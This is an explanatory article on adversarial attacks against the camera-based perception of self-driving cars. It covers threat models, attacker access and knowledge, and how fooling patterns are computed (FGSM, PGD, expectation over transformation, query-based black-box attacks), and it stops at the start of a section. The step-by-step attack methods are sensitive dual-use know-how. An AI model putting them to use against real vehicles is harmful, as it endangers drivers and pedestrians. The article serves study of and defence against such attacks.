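# Attacks on the vision systems of autonomous vehicles: what different attackers can do, and the case for detecting attacks

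## What does a self-driving car's vision do, and what counts as an attack on it?

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems perceive the road largely through cameras. A vision model, a program trained on many example images, identifies what the car must react to in each camera image, such as vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane lines, and estimates distances. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make such models give wrong answers. Since 2017 they have been testing whether someone with a printer and access to a road sign can do the same outdoors. This work is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on programs that learn from data.

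### From the camera to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, its front camera captures a frame, and an object detector searches the frame for objects. The detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software drops any box that scores below a set threshold. Two families of detector are common in the research. One-stage detectors such as YOLO search the frame in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then label them, which is slower but usually more accurate.

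A single frame has very little effect on what the car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe the remaining steps for this stop-sign case. A tracker links boxes from frame to frame, so that an object which keeps appearing in the right place becomes an established track and a stray false box does not. Full driving systems also include a prediction step, which estimates where other road users, such as a cyclist approaching the same junction, will be in the next few seconds. A planner then computes a path and speed that bring the car to a stop at the line, and a controller converts the plan into throttle, steering and brake commands. By then the car has moved, the camera takes its next picture from closer up, and the loop runs again. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one learned model that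 goes from images to driving commands.

The sign has to get through this chain in time. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards agency NIST, work out the deadline with a simple formula:

stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the terms are about 13 and 12 metres, so the car needs roughly 26 metres to stop. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25) it needs about 51. These figures assume a comfortable stop; Wang and colleagues put the braking distance alone at around 15 metres for the same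 speed. An error in one frame at 60 metres from the sign therefore does no harm, but an error that persists until the car is 15 metres away probably means that the car runs the sign.

### What cameras read and what other sensors measure

Many cars carry other sensors besides cameras. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it also measures speed directly and keeps working in darkness and bad weather. Neither is much use for print or colour. A lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole thirty metres ahead but can't read the word on it, and no radar can tell a red light from a green one. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, lists the colours of traffic lights and the content of road signs as the details its cameras interpret. Lidar can sometimes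 pick out lane markings, because it also records how strongly a surface reflects, and fresh paint can stand out. But *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), treats lane detection as a job for the camera too.

Manufacturers disagree about how much backup the cameras need. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system. Tesla's cars have eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar, according to Gupta and Passerone. The usual reason for combining sensors, a technique called sensor fusion, is to raise confidence in each detection (Waymo, 2021). This works well for solid objects, since a real pedestrian reflects laser light and a picture of one on a billboard has the wrong shape. It helps much less with the meaning of a sign, which lidar and radar can't check. A stored map can help, since it may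 already contain the stop sign, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps can be out of date and that temporary stop signs appear at roadworks and beside school buses. Cars therefore depend on their cameras most for signs, lights and lane lines.

How much a misread sign matters also depends on whether a person is supervising. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Systems up to level 2, including Tesla's Autopilot and ordinary lane-centring systems, are driver assistance. The car may steer and brake, but a human must watch the road throughout. At level 3, which Mercedes-Benz sells as Drive Pilot, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 robotaxi needs no driver within a defined area and set of conditions. Waymo reports that its robotaxis have driven nearly 200 million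 fully autonomous miles.

Camera-based sign reading is common in cars that people drive themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of it for at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. If an attack hides a speed-limit sign from one of these cars, the dashboard may not show the limit, but the driver can still read the sign. A robotaxi has no driver to notice the error, but it may have a map, a lidar and far more computing power. An attack's success on one kind of vehicle is therefore weak evidence that it would work on the other.

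### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Usually a human looking at the altered input would still get it right. Write x for the original image, f for the model and y for the correct answer. The attacker adds a perturbation δ (delta):

x' = x + δ, where f(x') ≠ y and δ stays within what the attacker can change

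An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, that is, if f(x') ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign.

The condition on δ matters because without it an attacker could replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of a cow and claim success. In purely digital experiments, the usual condition is a cap on size, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which under one common measure means that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. This cap makes little sense at the roadside, where an attacker can use a sticker to change a few pixels a great deal but can't shift every pixel in a car's camera by one per cent. For a sticker, δ is zero outside the sticker's outline, the sticker's colours must be printable, and the same pattern has to keep working as the car's distance and angle change. *Towards Robust Sensing for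 Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general definition, in which any function that alters the signal can replace addition, as long as the result stays close enough to the original.

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They studied image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and searched for the smallest change that would move a picture into a wrong class. They found one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero. Much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks with different designs or different training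 data, an effect called transfer.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An image has many pixels, and a neural network largely behaves as if it were adding up their weighted contributions, so tiny changes that all push the result in the same direction can add up to a large one. In their best-known demonstration, they changed a leading classifier's answer by altering the pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

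Similar attacks on spam filters predate both papers, and NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces them back to 2004. The problem persists. A recent theoretical paper is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), and convolutional networks are a standard design for processing images.

In an early attack on road signs, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. These results don't establish that the stickers would fool a self-driving car, because a person drove the car, the classifier worked on images cropped to the sign, and its output controlled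 nothing. A detector has the harder task of finding the sign in a full street scene, and a reply soon appeared, titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By the end of 2018, however, *Seeing isn't Believing* reported physical attacks on YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors with success rates of up to 92.4%, at distances from 1 to 25 metres.

### Attack, bad weather or plain error

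Vision models also fail without an attacker. Fog lowers contrast, signs fade, branches grow across them, and models make mistakes even on clear days. NIST excludes such flaws from its taxonomy of attacks, and Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog and darkness as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. Vassilev and colleagues use "adversarial" more loosely, to include a parked ambulance or a tree in front of a sign. The narrower usage seems better because the two problems call for different reasoning. Engineers can estimate how often fog occurs and how much it lowers detection. An attacker looks for the worst case and can cause it at a junction they choose. The comparison with random noise shows how much worse than chance that case can be.

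But the causes can look the same from inside the car. Vassilev and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph thousands of times and averaged the confidence of five detectors. For a safe stop, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, then stay at or above that level.

| Simulated condition | Average confidence at 25.55 m | What happened afterwards |
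|---|---|---|
| Clear day, nothing in the way | Above 0.75 | Kept rising |
| Clear day, parked ambulance covering part of the sign | About 0 | Passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | Near 0 | Reached 0.68, fell to 0.55, passed 0.75 at about 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree covering part of the sign | About 0.70 | Swung up and down until about 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | About 0.40 | Unstable, with several sharp drops |

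Only the last row involves tampering with the sign, and the scores alone don't distinguish it from the others, since another row has a lower score and at least one other is also erratic. Checking whether the detectors disagree wouldn't reliably reveal the tampering either. At about 32 metres, the average score for the altered sign had fallen to 0.15, and the five detectors largely agreed on that low score. All five were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, so a carmaker's own system would presumably do better in every case. It would still have the same problem, because a detector passes only a box, a label and a score to the rest of the driving system, with no record of why the score is low.

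Attackers can disguise an attack as ordinary vandalism. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to look like graffiti, reasoning that people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them. Real graffiti can also make a car miss a sign, but it is not an adversarial example if the person who painted it wasn't trying to fool a detector. Nor does a serious crash show that there was an attack. Nobody had attacked the cars in the two crashes that Gupta and Passerone cite as reasons to want more robust vision, a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and one in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian.

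### What an attack can break

When f is a detector, a hiding attack makes it miss a real object or sign, so the car may drive through a stop sign or fail to brake for a pedestrian. An appearing attack makes it detect something that isn't there, and the likely harm is sudden braking with traffic close behind. The sticker attack of 2017 changed the label instead, which in practice does both, because the detector misses the stop sign and reports a speed limit sign in its place. Attacks on lane lines or distance estimates fit these two categories less neatly, since the car still detects the object but gets its position wrong.

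Security engineers also sort attacks by whether they damage integrity, availability or confidentiality. Hiding and appearing attacks violate integrity, because the vision system keeps running but its output is wrong. An attack on availability stops the system from giving a useful answer in time. A strong light shone into the camera can do this, as can an input that takes unusually long to process. At 30 mph a car covers nearly seven metres in half a second, so a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. The categories overlap. A robotaxi that keeps stopping for phantom obstacles is out of service, just as it would be if its camera were blinded, and Gupta and Passerone rate altered inputs as a direct threat to integrity and an indirect one to availability.

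Confidentiality covers leaks of training data or of the model itself, which NIST classifies under "privacy". Stealing a model lets the thief prepare later attacks with full knowledge of the target (the white-box case) instead of probing it from outside (the black-box case), though the theft itself does not change how the car drives. Eykholt and colleagues assumed full knowledge for their stop-sign stickers, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's systems and obtain a close approximation of its model.

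## How do attackers differ in knowledge, access and means?

Researchers who design an attack have to make assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge of the model, access, equipment and skill. A statement of these assumptions is called a threat model. An attack's success rate means little without one, because a sticker that works only for someone with the carmaker's model files is much less dangerous than one that works for anyone with a printer.

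### Goals, means and timing

Attackers don't necessarily want a crash. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which tests attacks on complete driving programs in a simulator, the attacker wants the car to stop or leave its lane. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a driver who puts a fixed pattern on their own car so that a nearby automated car wrongly perceives it as cutting in, and brakes. This driver may want to cause danger or only to gain an advantage in traffic. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a large screen on the back of the car, and chooses patterns to show on it that influence how the victim's car drives.

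An attacker who uses a fixed pattern must choose it in advance and hope that it works from every relevant distance and angle. A screen lets the attacker change the pattern as the situation changes, but the attacker has to buy the screen and drive around with it in plain view. Attacking other sensors takes more capability than attacking cameras. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed for cameras as low, since a printed patch may be enough. They rate lidar as medium, because it takes a calibrated laser, and radar as medium to high, because it takes programmable radio equipment.

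Attackers can share skill more easily than equipment. One person with some knowledge of machine learning could compute a pattern and supply it to many others, who need no such knowledge to put up a printout.

Timing also varies widely. A sticker can stay on a sign for weeks. Someone shining a light at a camera has only a few seconds as the car approaches, and someone tampering with training data has to act long before the attack affects any car.

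Most attackers would also like to stay unnoticed, but it matters who might notice them. The simulator study drops this requirement on the grounds that no human is driving. That seems to make the attacker's task too easy, since pedestrians, other drivers and road crews can still see a strange poster beside a junction. Even so, attackers can probably hide more easily on the street than on a computer network. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, argue that defenders usually have the advantage in the digital world, while attackers have more freedom to act covertly in the physical one.

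### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually sort attackers' knowledge of the model into three levels. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture (its design), its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of it, and has to work from the inputs and outputs they can observe, or compute the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

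The term "black-box" covers two different situations. In some black-box methods, the attacker sends the target one image after another and uses each output to adjust the next image. This is feasible with a copy of the model, and perhaps with a car the attacker owns, but an attacker can't show a passing robotaxi thousands of trial images. *AD²* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the attacker can't query the target and can only prepare the attack on substitute models. This is closer to the position of a stranger at the roadside.

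It also helps to separate knowledge of the vision model from knowledge of the rest of the vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for 21 studies, which they selected from 9,748 search results. They kept only studies in which an attack on a learned model changed what a whole vehicle did, whether in simulation or in reality. Most of the vehicles were cars, and a few were drones. Their table gives these counts:

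| Knowledge of | White-box | Partial | Black-box only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 18 studies (3 also tested a black-box attack) | 0 | 3 |
| The rest of the vehicle | 1 | 2 | 18 |

The typical attacker in this research has full knowledge of the model but almost none of the rest of the car. The counts could easily be off by one or two, because many of the studies did not state their threat model and the reviewers had to infer it. The reviewers initially disagreed most about how to classify the attacker's knowledge. Their search ended in January 2024, but white-box access remains a common assumption in newer work, including the simulator study and *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, although the latter also allows for a transfer attack.

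Assuming white-box access is useful for showing roughly the worst an attacker could do, but much less useful for judging how likely an attack is. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider white-box attacks less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. Both conditions are easier to meet for some vehicles than for others. In the simulator study, the attacker downloads the parameters of an open-source model that the target uses. *Beyond Crash* assumes that an attacker can infer a lot from the make and model of the victim's vehicle.

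Only two of the 21 studies tested production cars. One used a Tesla Model S, and the other used a Tesla Model X and a Renault Captur with a Mobileye driver-assistance unit. Both treated the vision system as a black box. The white-box studies of cars used simulators or openly available driving software. An attacker can therefore affect a commercial car without white-box access, but two studies are too few to show how often black-box attacks succeed.

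The attacker's goal affects how much they need to know about the rest of the vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues argue that causing a particular failure, such as a swerve into the next lane, takes deeper knowledge of the system than causing any failure at all. The studies in their table support this only weakly, since 16 of the 21 aimed at a specific failure and 13 of those 16 treated the rest of the vehicle as a black box. Perhaps an attacker can predict some behaviour, such as braking for a pedestrian, without the source code. An attacker who knows that a car runs an attack detector can also try to design around it.

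### What the attacker can reach

Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical, remote and privileged access. Physical access lets an attacker alter objects in the scene or interfere with an exposed sensor. Remote access lets them manipulate signals or messages, and privileged access lets them change stored data, software or the model. The physical access needed varies with the attack, since an attacker has to go to a sign to put a sticker on it but needs a clear line of sight to a moving car to point a light at its camera.

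Judging by the actions that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list, the attacker altered the scene in 12 of their 21 studies, aimed a laser at a sensor in 2, changed data or software inside the system or data shared between vehicles in 5, and poisoned the training data in 2. *SoK* reports a related pattern, in which black-box attacks are mostly limited to cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar rely on white-box assumptions. It attributes this to visual manipulation being more practical. Another possible reason is that researchers have far more camera models to practise on.

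To find systematically where an attacker could interfere, Gupta and Passerone compare a vehicle's vision system with biometric systems, such as fingerprint scanners. Both have a sensor, a stage that extracts features, stored data and a decision at the end. Security researchers had already identified sixteen points that someone can attack in a biometric system, and Gupta and Passerone match these to the parts of a vision system. For example, a fake fingerprint on the scanner corresponds to an altered sign in front of the camera. They find that the sixteen points fall into three groups, which they call attack surfaces: the data, the model and the input. They then describe eight types of attack on these surfaces.

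| Surface | Attack | What the attacker does | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoning | Adds, deletes, alters or mislabels training examples | Privileged access to the data pipeline |
| Data | Exfiltration | Steals stored data | Phishing, malware or an insider |
| Model | Extraction | Copies the model or its behaviour | Repeated remote queries |
| Model | Logic corruption | Changes the model's parameters or structure | Privileged access to the model pipeline |
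| Model | Membership inference | Works out whether a given example was in the training data | Repeated remote queries |
| Model | Side-channel attack | Infers secrets from traces such as timing or power use | Often long physical closeness to the hardware |
| Input | Evasion | Alters what the sensors pick up | An object in the scene, or line of sight |
| Input | Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts and changes data between the sensors and the model | An exposed communication link |

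Poisoning, logic corruption, evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks directly corrupt the system's results. The other four mainly leak information.

Gupta and Passerone conclude that the input surface is the most exposed in practice, because an attacker can use cheap objects such as patches, printed signs or light sources without access to the underlying model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues agree that altering the environment looks easy, but they are more doubtful because most of the attacks they reviewed relied on white-box access to the model.

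The two surveys seem to describe different stages of the same attack. Putting up a patch is cheap and requires no access to the model, but computing a patch that works may require the target model or a good substitute for it. The input surface is therefore the most exposed one for attackers who already have a working pattern or don't need to compute one. How exposed it is to other attackers depends on how well attacks transfer between models. Gupta and Passerone base their conclusion on the access each attack requires, not on counts of real incidents.

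Attacks can also be sorted by when they happen. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a Lancaster University survey of 237 papers, divides a model's life into data collection, training and use ("inference" in the survey). Poisoning happens during data collection, and inserting a hidden trigger (a backdoor) happens during training. Attacks with altered road signs happen during use, as does model extraction, because the thief queries a model that is already running. A defender can use these stages to work out when to look for each attack, and the three surfaces to work out where.

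The Lancaster survey also criticises the classic ways of sorting attacks, which are based on what the attacker knows and when they act, and largely leave out whether the attacker alters a digital image or a physical object. The literature has a similar bias. Of the 68 papers on attacks that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, 49 came from general computer vision and only 19 from work on autonomous systems.

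Attacks on training and attacks on deployed cars can overlap. If a carmaker collects training images at a junction where someone has altered a sign, the sign could also poison the training data. Some systems use federated learning, in which each car trains on its own data and sends model updates to a central server, so a person who controls one car may be able to influence the training of all the others.

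### Why attackers don't form a single ranking

An extra ability can only add to what an attacker is able to do. Let C stand for everything an attacker knows and can reach, and A(C) for the set of attacks this makes possible. Then:

if C₁ ⊆ C₂, then A(C₁) ⊆ A(C₂)

Here ⊆ means "is contained in". The rule holds because an attacker can always leave an ability unused. Someone who has the model's parameters can ignore them and carry out a black-box attack, so their best option is at least as good as a black-box attacker's. White-box testing relies on this rule, since a car that resists every attack by someone with full knowledge and access to the roadside also resists someone with the same access and less knowledge. In practice, though, testers may not find the strongest attack. An ability may also be expensive or risky to use, so an attacker with more abilities doesn't necessarily have more attacks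 worth carrying out.

The rule compares two attackers only when one has everything the other has. For example, an employee who can alter training images may live on another continent and be unable to touch a particular stop sign. A passer-by can touch the sign but can't alter the images, so the rule doesn't rank either attacker as stronger.

The surveys' rankings of attackers are compatible with this, because they rank how hard it is to get into position and don't cover what each attacker can do once there. Gupta and Passerone describe a "clear hierarchy" of capability and access, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues treat attacks from outside the vehicle as the easiest to carry out and attacks from inside as the hardest. Gupta and Passerone also say that technical sophistication alone doesn't determine how exposed a system is. A simple roadside object is easy to copy at other junctions,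 and a stolen model is hard to obtain but useful against many vehicles.

Attackers can also use one ability to gain another. A person who buys a car and extracts its vision model could mount roadside attacks on other cars running the same model, without breaking into them.

### Five ways to make a car miss a stop sign

Suppose five people each want an automated car to drive past a particular stop sign without stopping. The table compares these attackers. The ratings are rough judgements, because the surveys give no prices or measurements of how often people notice an attack.

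| Attacker | Access | Cost | Reach across vehicles | Chance of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by who covers the sign | The sign | Almost nothing | Every passing car that relies on its cameras, but only at this sign | High, since human drivers lose the sign too |
| Someone with a public model and a printer | The sign | Cheap materials, some skill | Passing cars whose model resembles the public one; copies could go on other signs | Medium, since the pattern is visible but may pass for graffiti |
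| Someone with optical equipment | Line of sight to the sign or camera | Low to high, from a mirror to a calibrated laser | Cars that pass while the equipment is in use | Low to medium, since it may leave no trace but must be nearby |
| Someone inside the car's network | The car's computers | High, unless they are already in | One car, or many if the same way in works on all of them | Low at the roadside; security monitoring may reveal it |
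| Insider in the training pipeline | Training images or labels | Little money, but a trusted position | Potentially every car that receives the model | Low at the roadside; data checks or tests may reveal it |

A passer-by who puts a bag over a sign has the least skill but affects the widest range of models, because no camera can read a covered sign. The covered sign may achieve the same goal as an adversarial example, though it isn't one, since a human can't read it either. But someone will probably report it soon, and a car with an up-to-date map may stop anyway.

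The person with the printer matches the attacker in the simulator study, who knows the model but has no access to the car's other sensors, rules or controls. The printed attack can last longer than a covered sign because human drivers can still read the sign and have less reason to complain. But it depends on the software in the passing cars, which the attacker may not know. Optical equipment gives the attacker more control over which car to target, because the operator can wait for the intended one, but the equipment must be in place when that car arrives.

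An attacker inside the car's network can do far more than fool the camera. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include a study in which malware altered the results of object detection and tracking, so that a car ahead seemed to disappear. Such an attacker might also be able to change the map or interfere with the brakes, and might choose to tamper with vision mainly because the result looks like an ordinary perception error. Breaking in is the hard part, but the experiments in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) begin after the attacker has done so, and use research vehicles that lack the security measures of commercial ones. The results therefore help assess the damage an attacker could do after a break-in, but not how likely a break-in is.

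The training insider could reach the most cars, but a model that missed every stop sign would fail the carmaker's tests. The insider would do better to make the model miss stop signs only when a chosen mark is present. Somebody then has to put that mark on or near the sign. The insider could travel there or recruit an accomplice, who would need no more skill than the passer-by.

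## How is a pattern that fools a vision model computed?

To train a vision model, engineers repeatedly adjust its parameters so that its answers on example images become less wrong. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can use almost the same procedure, but keep the parameters fixed and adjust the image so that the answer becomes more wrong. Most attacks in this field are versions of this idea. Attackers who can't see inside the model mostly look for ways to approximate it.

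### The gradient and the one-step method

Training and attack both use a loss, L(θ, x, y). This single number measures how far the model's output for image x is from the correct answer y, given the parameters θ (theta). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, lists, for each colour value in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that value alone went up slightly. Software can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so it takes little computation even for a large image.

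Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. So every colour value moves by the same small amount ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't.

A simple linear score shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 input values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The average absolute weight is 0.01. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003 on average, but they all push the same way:

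10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

An image that scored 2 now scores −1, so the model no longer classifies it as a stop sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights had the same absolute value, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.03, a hundredth of the attacker's change. With more inputs, the attacker can move the score further without changing any single input by more than 0.03, as long as the weights don't shrink in proportion.

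Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered with the same ε.

### Many small steps

A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image, so one large step may miss the most damaging perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

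xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α (alpha) is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong answer they want and takes steps that reduce it.

Researchers often set the permitted range at 16/255. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so under this limit each number can differ from its original value by at most 16, or about 6% of the full range. A red value of 200 has to stay between 184 and 216, however many steps the attack takes.

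PGD became a standard test largely because of an experiment by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. They could not rule out rare, more damaging perturbations that gradient-based methods would miss, so withstanding PGD does not prove that a model is safe.

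An attack on an object detector needs a slightly different loss, because a detector can get both the label and the position of an object wrong. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) summed the two errors and ran PGD against a Faster R-CNN detector on 1,000 street images. The attack could remove, create or shift bounding boxes.

They measured the damage in mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the detector find more real objects, but more of its boxes are false. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class, such as pedestrians, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Even on unaltered images, the detector scored only 30.2, partly because small objects are hard to find. It scored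 54.4 on large objects and 12.4 on small ones.

| Limit on the change per colour value | Detector's mAP |
|---|---|
| No attack | 30.2 |
| 1/255 | 28.4 |
| 2/255 | 25.4 |
| 4/255 | 18.7 |
| 8/255 | 4.2 |
| 16/255 | 0.18 |

A change of one level had little effect on this detector on average, though it had been enough to flip a classifier's answer in the 2014 demonstration. A change of 16 levels made the detector practically useless.

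These perturbations cover the whole image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed only the part of the image showing the car ahead. They attacked the driving model of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model estimates the distance to that car. When the car was within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 metres, the one-step method 18.34 metres, and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, 34.45 metres. When the car was between 20 and 40 metres away, Auto-PGD caused an average error of only 8.43 metres, probably because a nearby car fills more of the image, so the attacker can change more pixels.

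But the same study found Auto-PGD surprisingly weak against a stop-sign detector, which scored about 95 under the attack and about 70 under random noise, on a more lenient version of mAP. An optimised attack should not do worse than noise of the same size, so this result probably reflects how the attack was set up more than how robust the detector is. It is a good reason to be careful with claims that a model is robust because one attack failed.

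### One pattern for many views

The perturbations so far suit one particular image, and they often stop working when the viewpoint changes slightly. A sticker on a sign has to work in a whole series of images as the car approaches, in whatever light there is. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the variation into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern x' that maximises

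E[log P(y* | t(x'))] − λ · E[d(t(x'), t(x))]

Here t is one way the pattern might appear to the model, for example from the left, far away and in dim light. E is the average over every t the attacker wants to allow for. P(y* | t(x')) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong answer y* for that view. The second term penalises visible differences, measured by d, between the altered object and the original, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. For physical objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over camera distance, the object's position and rotation, background, brightness, camera noise and errors in the printed colours.

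The software can't compute this average exactly because there are infinitely many views, so at each step it draws a small random batch of them, simulates how the pattern would look in each, and follows the average gradient. Gradients have to pass through the simulation, so the attacker needs a mathematical model of the path from print to camera as well as the vision model. The simulation can be crude. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed this way and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. A printed baseball was less effective. The classifier labelled it "espresso", the chosen answer, in 59 photographs and labelled it correctly in 10.

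According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues used a similar average for their stop-sign stickers and added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

This reliability requires a more visible pattern. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and that no pattern works if the range is too wide. They also give no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. Even within the range, a pattern can have a high average score and still fail in some conditions. For example, a pattern that works at most distances but fails at 30 metres still scores well, although the car also takes pictures at 30 metres.

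### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker without the model's parameters can't compute the gradient, but may be able to estimate it. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can add a little random noise to an image, subtract the same noise from another copy, and compare the two scores. The difference shows whether adding that noise helps the attack. Averaging these comparisons over many random noise patterns approximates the gradient, and the attacker can then proceed as in PGD. *Square Attack* (2019) instead tries random square-shaped changes, guided by the scores, without estimating the gradient. It needs far fewer queries than earlier score-based methods.

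Some systems return only a final answer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that this can be enough to compute a pattern that fools the model. The method starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original picture, such as random noise. It moves this image towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label still differs from the original's. The image gradually comes to look like the original while staying just across the model's decision boundary. On standard image classifiers, the perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks.

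The less the target returns, the more queries the attacker needs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured this for targeted attacks on one image classifier:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top answer and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
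| The top answer only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Newer methods need fewer queries, and an untargeted attack is easier, but the attacker must still be able to submit chosen images, for instance to an online service, and see the top label each time. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes this access.

Autonomous cars are a natural target for decision-based attacks, as Brendel and colleagues noted, because they don't reveal their scores, but they are also very slow to query. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked a production car's sign reader. They could see only its final output, and the system worked only while the car was moving, so testing a sign on it meant printing the sign at full size and driving past. If each trial took one minute, 11,550 trials would take eight days without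 a break, and 2.7 million about five years. Each trial would also be noisier than a digital query, since the light and the car's position change between passes. Morgulis and colleagues instead screened about 1,500 candidate signs by showing them on a television to a different classifier, and printed only a small selection.

Some trials may also be worse for the attacker than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises decision-based methods for treating all queries as equally bad for the attacker. It notes that one method designed to avoid the worse queries still makes about ten million others for every thousand of them. Someone who repeatedly drives past strange signs on a public road has a similar problem, because every pass is slow and some may attract attention.

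### Attacking a substitute

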